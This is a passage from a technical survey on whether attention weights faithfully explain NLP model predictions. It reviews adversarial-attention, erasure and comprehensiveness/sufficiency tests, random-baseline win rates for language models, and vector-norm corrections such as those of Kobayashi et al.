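The two sets of weights give the same prediction, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 0.42. Any weight on the first word gives a sum of 2, as long as the other two words share the remaining weight equally.

New weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the right weighted sum. A film review of average length has 179 weights to adjust, which leaves a lot of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point and say it is no surprise that the search succeeds.

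The tolerance lets the sum vary even more when a prediction is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a sum of about −4.6, but any sum below −3.9 gives a probability within 0.01 of that. For an undecided review, with a probability of 0.5, the sum could move by only 0.04 in either direction.

The recurrent encoder probably also makes it easier for a different highlight to give the same prediction. The hidden state at "was" can contain information about "waste", so putting the weight on "was" may still pass that information to the output layer. Jain and Wallace report that attention also does better on this test with their averaging encoder.

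Sometimes no very different set of weights gives the same prediction. Suppose three words contribute 3, −1 and −1, and their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the sum is 2.6. Because the weights must add up to 1, no other weight on the first word gives that sum. Jain and Wallace saw this pattern in discharge summaries that the model classified as diabetic. The search found only similar weights for those summaries, but it found very different ones for patients classified as not diabetic.

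### The argument and the objections

Jain and Wallace's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A highlight presents its darkest words as responsible for the prediction.
2. If those words are responsible, moving the attention to very different words should change the prediction.
3. For many texts, it doesn't.
4. The alternative highlight is then an equally good explanation. Since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, it is misleading to present either highlight as the reason.

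Step 3 is an experimental result, and few dispute it. The disagreement is about steps 2 and 4.

Step 2 fails if a text contains several sufficient reasons. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, give the example of a favourable review with several passages, any one of which would be enough for the label if it received a high weight. Jain and Wallace anticipate this reply. They think a model should highlight all the reasons, but accept that others may be satisfied with a highlight that shows only one.

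This reply doesn't work for the "waste" review, because "was" is not a reason to dislike a film. But if the hidden state at "was" contains information about "waste", the prediction may depend on "waste" under both sets of weights. The original highlight would then mark the right word, but the size of that word's attention weight would not be the reason it is right.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the network computes attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, while Jain and Wallace's search bypasses that component and picks new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace say that their adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters. Ju and colleagues (2021), whom Bibal and colleagues quote, call the manipulation meaningless because a network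 with swapped weights is no longer a trained model.

That seems too strong. Changing one part while holding the rest fixed is an ordinary way to find out what that part does. The swap shows that, given these hidden states, the output hardly depends on which positions get the weight, though it doesn't show that the trained model could have attended to "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to step 4. They regard attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second highlight doesn't make the first one false. Several highlights can coexist if each only has to be a plausible account of the decision. But if a highlight is supposed to show which words led the model to its output, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that asking for a single explanation, or a few closely related ones, is a well-defined requirement.

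### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the same kind of recurrent classifier. One is the comparison with equal weights that showed how little attention helps on the news datasets. The table shows F1 scores for all six datasets.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
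| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their other tests and kept SST as a borderline case. Learned attention weights contribute nothing on the news datasets, so swapping them is bound to be harmless, which weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from those datasets. The evidence from IMDB still holds, because learned weights improve the score a little there and Jain and Wallace's search still finds alternatives. Attention helps most on Diabetes, where Jain and Wallace also had the most trouble finding alternatives.

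To measure how much attention weights vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters, and compared their attention weights with the original network's. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable, so variation between seeds can't account for the adversarial weights there. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between seeds, which makes Jain and Wallace's high JSD scores for that group less impressive.

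The diabetes result is still a problem for someone reading the highlights, because networks trained in the same way on the same data would highlight the same discharge summary quite differently. Each highlight might be accurate for its own network, but the reader couldn't assume that it shows how such classifiers generally recognise a patient without diabetes.

### Training a whole model to attend elsewhere

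To meet their own objection about untrained weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial networks. Such a network has to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. For each text, training minimises

TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(adversary's weights ‖ original weights)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/βₜ), where α is the adversary's attention weights and β is the original model's. A larger λ gives more weight to making the adversary's attention differ from the original's. The adversary has to use the same parameters for every text, so training can't choose a word to highlight for each review individually, as Jain and Wallace's search does.

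The table shows the most accurate adversaries with an average JSD above 0.4.

| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Some of the difference in predictions comes from retraining alone. On IMDB, a network trained only to imitate the original (λ = 0) has an average TVD of 0.011 and a JSD of 0.043. Raising the JSD to 0.405 therefore adds only 0.003 to the TVD. With a larger λ, the JSD reaches 0.615, not far below the maximum, and the F1 score is still 0.905.

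These figures support Jain and Wallace on film reviews. On SST, too, the JSD can rise to about 0.62 with almost no loss in performance. On diabetes, however, an adversary with a JSD of 0.646 has an F1 score of only 0.690, slightly below that of the network with equal weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also say that Jain and Wallace's experiment considerably exaggerates the effect, because searching separately for each text finds weights further from the originals for the same change in the prediction. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial network gave several words weights above 0.1.

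A trained adversary has its own encoder, which may store the evidence at different positions, so it and the original network may reach the same label in different ways. If so, the adversary's highlight is weak evidence about whether the original's highlight is accurate. The experiment does show that a network doesn't have to learn one particular highlight to be highly accurate.

### Guiding a simpler network

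Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention comes from a network that processes each word separately. They fixed its attention weights in advance, during both training and testing, and compared weights from different sources. They argued that the adversarial weights should be as useful to this network as the learned ones if the two were equally good explanations. The table again shows F1 scores.

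| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights are more useful than the ones the word-level network learns itself, so they are not arbitrary. On SST and IMDB, the adversarial weights are much worse than equal weights, presumably because they shift weight away from the informative words. Anaemia is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the dataset's many positive cases, each containing a few telling words that are hard for an adversary to avoid.

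On SST, the learned weights give 0.824, equal weights give 0.812, and the adversarial weights give 0.592. Most of the gap between the learned and adversarial weights therefore comes from the harm done by the adversarial weights. Comparing only those two overstates the value of the learned weights.

The test also changes the question from whether the weights explain the recurrent network's prediction to whether they pick out words that are good evidence for the label. A word-level network can only use what is in the word itself, so it does better when the weights fall on words like "dull" than when they fall on "was". The recurrent network can find information about "dull" at other positions. Its weights may therefore pick out words that are good evidence for the label even when its own prediction would be the same without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter likewise describe the weights as encoding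 a measure of word importance that is not tied to one model.

Their conclusion is more cautious than their title. They say that adversarial attention weights exist for recurrent classifiers on some tasks, which should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. They don't think this affects work that only aims for plausible explanations.

### Tasks with a second text

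Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that critics of attention, including Jain and Wallace, drew their conclusions mostly from text classification, which is an unsuitable test. When a classifier reads only one text, its query is fixed, so each word's score depends only on the hidden state at that position. Attention then works like a gate, a component that multiplies each input by a number computed from that input. They conclude that the weights in such a classifier don't reflect its reasoning. They think attention can explain the output in entailment, question answering and translation, where the query comes from another text or from the translation so far.

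They replaced the learned weights on each kind of task. The table shows the change in accuracy (in percentage points), or in BLEU for translation.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
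| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Much of this contrast may come from the design of the networks. In the main entailment network, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. When the weights are all equal, the classifier gets no information about the hypothesis, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

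So the weights do determine the output in this network, as Vashishth and colleagues say. But the drop measures the effect of losing the second text, not how much it matters that the weights fall on the right words. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) in which shuffling the weights of recurrent networks made little difference, even though the tasks included entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection. If the classifiers in that study also received the second text by a route other than attention, that could explain the conflict.

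Shuffling is also a weaker test than a deliberate search, because it can change most predictions even when a carefully chosen alternative would leave them intact. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives in all their datasets, including those for entailment and question answering. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the alternative weights in such examples select another occurrence of the right answer. The network still answers "garden", but the highlighted "garden" would be the one in the sentence about John.

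The argument about gates is also incomplete. A gate that let "dull" through and blocked every other word would largely determine the prediction, so highlighting "dull" would be accurate. Whether a weight matters depends on what the hidden states contain, not on whether the component counts as a gate.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction, for 100 examples with learned weights and 100 with shuffled weights.

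| Task | Weights | Words judged relevant | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Learned | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB | Shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI | Learned | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI | Shuffled | 22% | 24% |

On IMDB, the highlights turned into nonsense while most of the predictions stayed correct. This matches Jain and Wallace's finding, and here human readers also confirmed that the new highlights look different.

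Vashishth and colleagues also claim that attention weights agree with other importance measures when the input is a pair of texts. Neely and colleagues later found low agreement for both pairs and single texts. The other measures also agreed poorly with one another on pairs, so the low agreement there isn't specific to attention.

### Transformers

Almost all of these experiments used recurrent networks with one attention step. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, layer by layer, and this hurt performance on all three kinds of task, including those with a single text. But a transformer uses attention to build its hidden states, so shuffling the weights in many heads disrupts far more than the final weighted sum. We can't tell from this experiment whether carefully chosen weights could replace the learned ones.

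A mathematical argument by Naim and Asher, building on a 2020 proof by Brunner and colleagues, suggests that different attention weights could give the same prediction, at least for long texts. An attention head's output at one position is a weighted sum of value vectors. If each value vector has 64 entries, new weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave that output unchanged, and one more to add up to 1. A text with more than 65 positions has more weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output, and the rest of the network then produces the same prediction. But the argument only guarantees that small changes are possible, and the resulting highlights might look the same to a reader.

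Naim and Asher propose removing the part of the weights that does not affect the weighted sum. Their method projects all sets of weights with the same weighted sum to a single set, which they call efficient attention. In the earlier example with contributions of 2, 1 and 3, both (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This removes the ambiguity, but the new highlight gives all three words equal weight.

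They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but it can be. For example, if three words contribute 0, 1 and 5 and have attention weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the projection gives them efficient attention of about −0.03, 0.15 and 0.88.

The method does not settle the 2019 dispute either. Naim and Asher tested it only on recurrent classifiers, where an adversarial distribution has to match the final prediction but not the whole weighted sum. SST sentences average 19 words, and the hidden states in Jain and Wallace's networks have at least 128 entries. With fewer words than entries, usually only one set of weights produces a given weighted sum, so the projection changes neither the learned nor the adversarial weights.

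Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of classifier, including the transformer BERT, on gender-biased data. A penalty during training discouraged attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words for their predictions, but the highlights no longer showed them.

Ordinary training can produce very different weights without any such penalty. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers to continue sequences of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to identify the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. Most of their models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention did not show the expected focus on that opening bracket.

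Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the bracket task even with equal attention weights in its second layer. Each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the sum, and the later layers compute the answer from what remains. The useful information is in the vectors that the model adds up, which a highlight doesn't show.

They also trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the models' attention weights on one sequence, using the sum of squared differences. Two models differed on average by 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random weights. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. Restricting what the encoder can mix into its vectors may therefore make attention weights much more consistent, at least on a task this simple.

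## What happens when the highlighted items are removed

An erasure test removes the highlighted items and measures how much the prediction changes. The 2019 experiments that swapped attention weights kept every hidden state available and only moved the weight between them. Erasure comes closer to what most readers of a highlight want to know, which is whether the prediction would have been different without a highlighted word such as "dull". Researchers can remove an item inside the model, at the attention step, or delete the word from the text before it enters the model.

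### Removing items at the attention step

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items inside the model by setting their attention weights to zero. They then rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and ran the output layer on the new weighted sum. Without rescaling, the sum would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur during training.

In the worked example at the start, erasing "dull" changes the label to positive. With a recurrent encoder, however, the hidden states at the other three words might still contain information about "dull", which this method does not remove. Serrano and Smith accepted this because they were testing the modest claim that attention weights show how much each hidden state matters to the layers after the attention step.

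Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten possible labels. Half used Yang and colleagues' two-level design, and in those Serrano and Smith erased whole sentences. The other half had a single attention step over all the words.

For each text, one study compared the effect of erasing the most attended item with that of erasing another item chosen at random. The most attended item nearly always had the larger effect on the output probabilities, and most exceptions involved two items with similar weights. The weights therefore carry some information about importance, but the two effects were often almost equal, even when the weights differed by 0.4.

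In the two-level networks with recurrent encoders, erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted label for only 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Erasing a random sentence changed it for about 2 to 5%.

These figures don't prove that the most attended sentence was unimportant in the other texts. As Serrano and Smith point out, a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to identify it. Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and multiplying their vectors by θ gives 2, 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.7, of which the first sentence supplies 1.0. If we erase that sentence, the second takes over most of its weight and the sum falls only to 1.4. The label stays the same, although the erased sentence had supplied more than half of the original sum.

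### How many items have to go

To allow for such duplicates, Serrano and Smith also erased items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. If a ranking puts the items behind the decision at the top, removing a few should change the label. Trying every set of items would have taken too long, so they compared attention with three other rankings. One was random, one used the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one used that gradient multiplied by the weight.

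In the simple classifier, the gradient ranks items by how strongly their hidden states favour the predicted label, and the product ranks them by their contribution to the weighted sum. An invented example shows how these rankings can differ from attention:

| Sentence | Attention weight | θ · sentence vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.2 | −2 | −0.40 |

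The sum is 0.75, so the label is "positive". Removing items in order of attention takes out A first, which raises the sum to 1.0, and the label doesn't change until B is removed as well. The other two rankings put B first, and removing it lowers the sum to −0.21, which changes the label.

In ten of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals than the attention ranking did for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Attention often did better than the random ranking, and the product often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

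Duplicate evidence can't easily explain these results, because all four rankings were tested on the same texts with the same duplicates. The rankings also differ in more than the order of the many words with tiny weights. In most networks, the items removed using the gradient ranking typically had about 0.25 less total attention weight than those removed using the attention ranking.

Part of the gap probably arises because the gradient ranking starts with the items that favour the predicted label, whereas a large attention weight may belong to an item that counts against it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test ties importance to the winning label, so an item with a large weight could be influential and still be rated unimportant by the test. But a reader who took such an item as a reason for the label because it had the darkest highlight would be wrong.

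The gradient ranking's advantage also depends on removing several items. In 14 of the 24 networks, erasing the gradient ranking's top item changed the label less often than erasing the most attended item. Erasing the product's top item changed the label more often than erasing the most attended item in all 24, so the product would be the best choice for highlighting a single item.

In the recurrent networks with one attention step over the words, the label often changed only after most of the words were removed. In those cases, the few dark words in a highlight were not enough to account for the decision. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, the label changed after far fewer removals. Without any encoder it changed even sooner, and the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion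 that the encoder's mixing of words is part of the problem.

### Removing words from the text

Deleting a word from the text removes it from every hidden state. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores based on such deletions. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, and its creators include both Jain and Wallace. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the full text x, and r for the highlighted words:

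comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.60 without the highlighted words and 0.85 for the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are removed, here 0.30. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, here 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, since low sufficiency means the highlighted words were nearly enough by themselves.

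The two scores treat duplicate evidence differently. If a highlight marks "dull" but not "tedious" in a review that contains both, it can score very well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. A highlight that shows all the reasons, as Jain and Wallace wanted, therefore does better on comprehensiveness, while one that shows a single reason can still do well on sufficiency. Li and colleagues used the idea behind sufficiency when they ran a medical coding model on only its 200 most attended tokens.

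Attention gives every word a weight, so the researcher also has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. The table shows comprehensiveness for a network that passes BERT's output through a recurrent encoder and one attention step.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
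| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention clearly does better than random selection only on the film reviews. On FEVER, deleting the most attended words affects the prediction almost exactly as much as deleting random ones. On e-SNLI, the most attended words preserve less of the prediction than random words do, with a sufficiency score of 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better).

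LIME leads partly because it works by removing words, as the test does. The result still influenced *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers affects explanations of language models. The paper uses both *ERASER* scores, and it uses LIME and a related method partly because DeYoung and colleagues had found this kind of explanation more comprehensive than attention.

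### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to these tests is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the prediction changes, the model may have lost the evidence it needed, or it may be responding oddly to broken text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the problem more precisely. They point out that for a single trained model, removing the words is clearly what caused the change. But the model was not trained to handle inputs with words removed, so its response depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed.

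They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The input is then just the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the model's prediction is largely arbitrary. Every importance score for this model depends on that prediction, although people expect these scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

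The size of the problem depends on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy in BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. Blocking all attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token lowered accuracy the least. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on SST by up to 10 percentage points more. Deleting the words, as *ERASER* does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 5 points more than blocking attention did.

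Their remedy was to train the model on incomplete text as well, by adding a copy of each example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Comprehensiveness scores fell, often by a lot, after models were retrained on fragments of text. In one test, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the average comprehensiveness of these sets was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar input can strongly affect the scores. But the retrained models may also have learned to use more of the duplicate evidence in a text, so that removing a few words affects their predictions less. We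 can't tell from the drop in scores how much each effect contributed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same remedy from the start of training. Its 8-billion-parameter model learns by filling in masked positions, so a missing word is a normal input. This can't help someone who has to check a highlight from an existing model, because retraining would produce a different model.

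### Comparing highlights with random words

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tests whether highlighted words do better than random words under the same treatment. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deletes the others or replaces them with tokens from other texts, so it is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness.

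They measure how much of the prediction survives, using the model's score for an empty text as the zero point:

signal kept = (score for the kept words − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text gets 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting all the other words lowers the score to 0.72, so the highlighted words keep (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the full text's gain over the empty text.

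Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the highlighted words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. A highlight no better than chance would win about half the time, and they call an average win rate above 60% faithful. When they replace the other words instead of deleting them, the same two words keep only 0.39 of the signal and the win rate drops to 68%.

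The random sets matter because removing almost anything can damage a prediction. In a related test on written reasoning steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a high comprehensiveness score on AG News (0.96) but a win rate of only 36%.

The table gives win rates for attention, averaged over all layers and heads, on two of the four English datasets.

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
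|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

Llama 3.2's attention on e-SNLI looks very good under deletion and worse than chance under replacement, while Qwen's stays near 77% under both. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the highlight. This is sensible because deletion leaves a broken text and replacement can introduce words that suggest a different answer. Comparing with random sets of the same size cancels out the damage common to all such sets, but the effect of deletion or replacement may still depend on which words remain.

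Attention has a win rate above 60% under both treatments in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Six of these are on e-SNLI and four on IMDB, but none is on SST, whose sentences are short. Attention highlights in language models therefore often contain information about the prediction, but nobody can assume this for a particular model and task without testing it.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates for attention and gradients are below 50%. Six of those are within three points of 50%, so they may only reflect chance. Gradients account for 14 of the 18. In several film-review sentences, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked the word "a" highest and the adjectives low. Attention does worse under replacement than under deletion, with seven of its 28 win rates below 50% instead of four.

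Gradients did better in Serrano and Smith's experiments, but those were gradients with respect to attention weights, not scores for the input words. The models and the removal method also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Small changes to the set-up, such as a different prompt, can also affect the results. On SST, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five classification prompts. A team that rewrites its prompt would therefore have to test its highlights again.

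A high average win rate doesn't guarantee that any single highlight is good, either. Basu and Chakraborty tested texts individually with BERT, comparing each text's attention highlight with 100 random sets. The attention highlight was significantly better than random in 33% of the IMDB reviews and in none of the 500 SST sentences. The SST result looks worse than it is, because with 100 random sets and the study's correction for multiple testing, no sentence can pass unless at least 50 of the 500 do.

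*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also compares highlighted words with the same number of random words, but it counts how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring how much that label's score changes. The count is easier to interpret, but it misses any loss of confidence that doesn't change the label.

### Partial removal and generated text

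Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a less severe form of removal, which randomly replaces word vectors with zeros instead of cutting out a fixed set of words. A word's importance score sets the probability that its vector is kept. The researcher repeats this many times and averages the change in the model's output. To measure comprehensiveness, the test reverses the probabilities, so that the vectors of important words are more likely to be replaced.

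Huang and Chan found a flaw in the existing version of this test. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so it can get a better result without ranking the words any better. On IMDB reviews, random scores got a better sufficiency result than attention, but they kept 80 words on average while attention kept 17. Huang and Chan corrected this by adjusting each method's scores until all methods kept the same expected number of words.

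The table shows results of the corrected test for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, using attention from the last layer and averaged over five datasets. In this version of the test, higher is better for both measures.

| Measure | Model | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | One model | 0.493 | 0.427 |
| Sufficiency | The other model | 0.461 | 0.365 |
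| Comprehensiveness | One model | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Comprehensiveness | The other model | 0.507 | 0.499 |

Attention beats random scores on sufficiency but not clearly on comprehensiveness. The most attended words seem to contain useful evidence, but the rest of the text often contains enough evidence without them. The averages of 0.768 and 0.779 depend heavily on BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 on that model and random scores average 0.50, so the near tie isn't a reliable sign that attention is no better than chance.

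Language models that write longer answers pose a further problem because they can also draw on what they learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested this on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, by removing the source sentences that an explanation had selected and checking whether the model's new text still implied the original sentence. Removal had a limited effect for every method tested, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to write plausible text from memory. For example, if a sentence in the prompt gives a scientist's birthplace and the model also learned it in training, deleting the sentence may change nothing, even if the model had used it when it was there.

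## Why a large weight need not mean a large influence, and how measures correct for it

In the erasure tests, removing the most attended words often changed the prediction very little. One reason is that each weight multiplies a vector, which may be very short, contain information from several words, or count against the predicted label. Researchers have proposed corrections for each of these problems.

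### The length of the vectors

Suppose an attention head gives "the" a weight of 0.8 and "dull" a weight of 0.2. If the vector for "the" has a length of 0.1 and the vector for "dull" has a length of 2, then "the" adds a vector of length 0.08 to the weighted sum and "dull" adds one of length 0.4. A highlight based on the weights makes "the" four times as dark as "dull", although "dull" adds a vector five times as long.

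Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight. They write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i puts on position j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head's learned transformations. Their measure is the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), the vector that position j adds to the sum. To combine the heads in a layer, they add a word's vectors from all the heads before taking the length, so contributions in opposite directions cancel.

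They applied the measure to BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs with a separator marker after each paragraph. In a typical head, vector lengths vary by about 22% around their average, so for many words the weight and the product are similar. In one head, though, the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66.

The two measures differ most at the separators. Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that BERT gives separators very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators with larger weights tend to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Highlights based on the raw weights would therefore make BERT seem to rely heavily on a punctuation-like marker that contributes little.

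BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common word, has a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. So BERT seems to limit the influence of words like "the" mainly by shortening their vectors, which an attention highlight doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also returned to translation, where reference alignments exist. They trained a German-to-English transformer and linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. The table shows the error rate of these links in the best layer. A row of attention weights can belong either to the word the network is about to output or to the one it has just output.

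| English word that the row belongs to | Attention weights | Vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just written | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Using vector lengths reduces the error by about 5 or 6 points, while assigning each row to the previous word reduces it by 16 to 18. When the network is about to write "student", for example, its early layers attend to the German "ein", the counterpart of the "a" it has just written. Reading these rows as Bahdanau and colleagues read theirs would therefore link many words to the wrong counterpart. With both changes, the alignments are somewhat more accurate than those of the alignment program fast_align (28.4 error), but less accurate than those of GIZA++ (21.0), another alignment program.

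A user without reference alignments has to choose the layer another way. Choosing the layer with the largest average contribution finds the best layer for the second row of the table, but for the first row it finds a layer with an error of 83.0.

The length of the weighted vector is more informative than the weight alone because it depends on both the weight and the vector it multiplies, but it still describes only one step of the model's computation. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, and its length doesn't show whether the word supports the predicted label.

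### Weights that cancel out

Weights can also have no effect because the vectors they multiply cancel one another. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that a head's output no longer determines its weights once a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT). Naim and Asher build on this result.

They subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. Of all the sets of numbers that give the same output, it has the smallest sum of squares. In the earlier example with contributions of 2, 1 and 3, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both have an effective attention of about (0.29, 0.14, 0.43). These numbers add up to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative. Naim and Asher wanted weights that still add up to 1, so they designed efficient attention.

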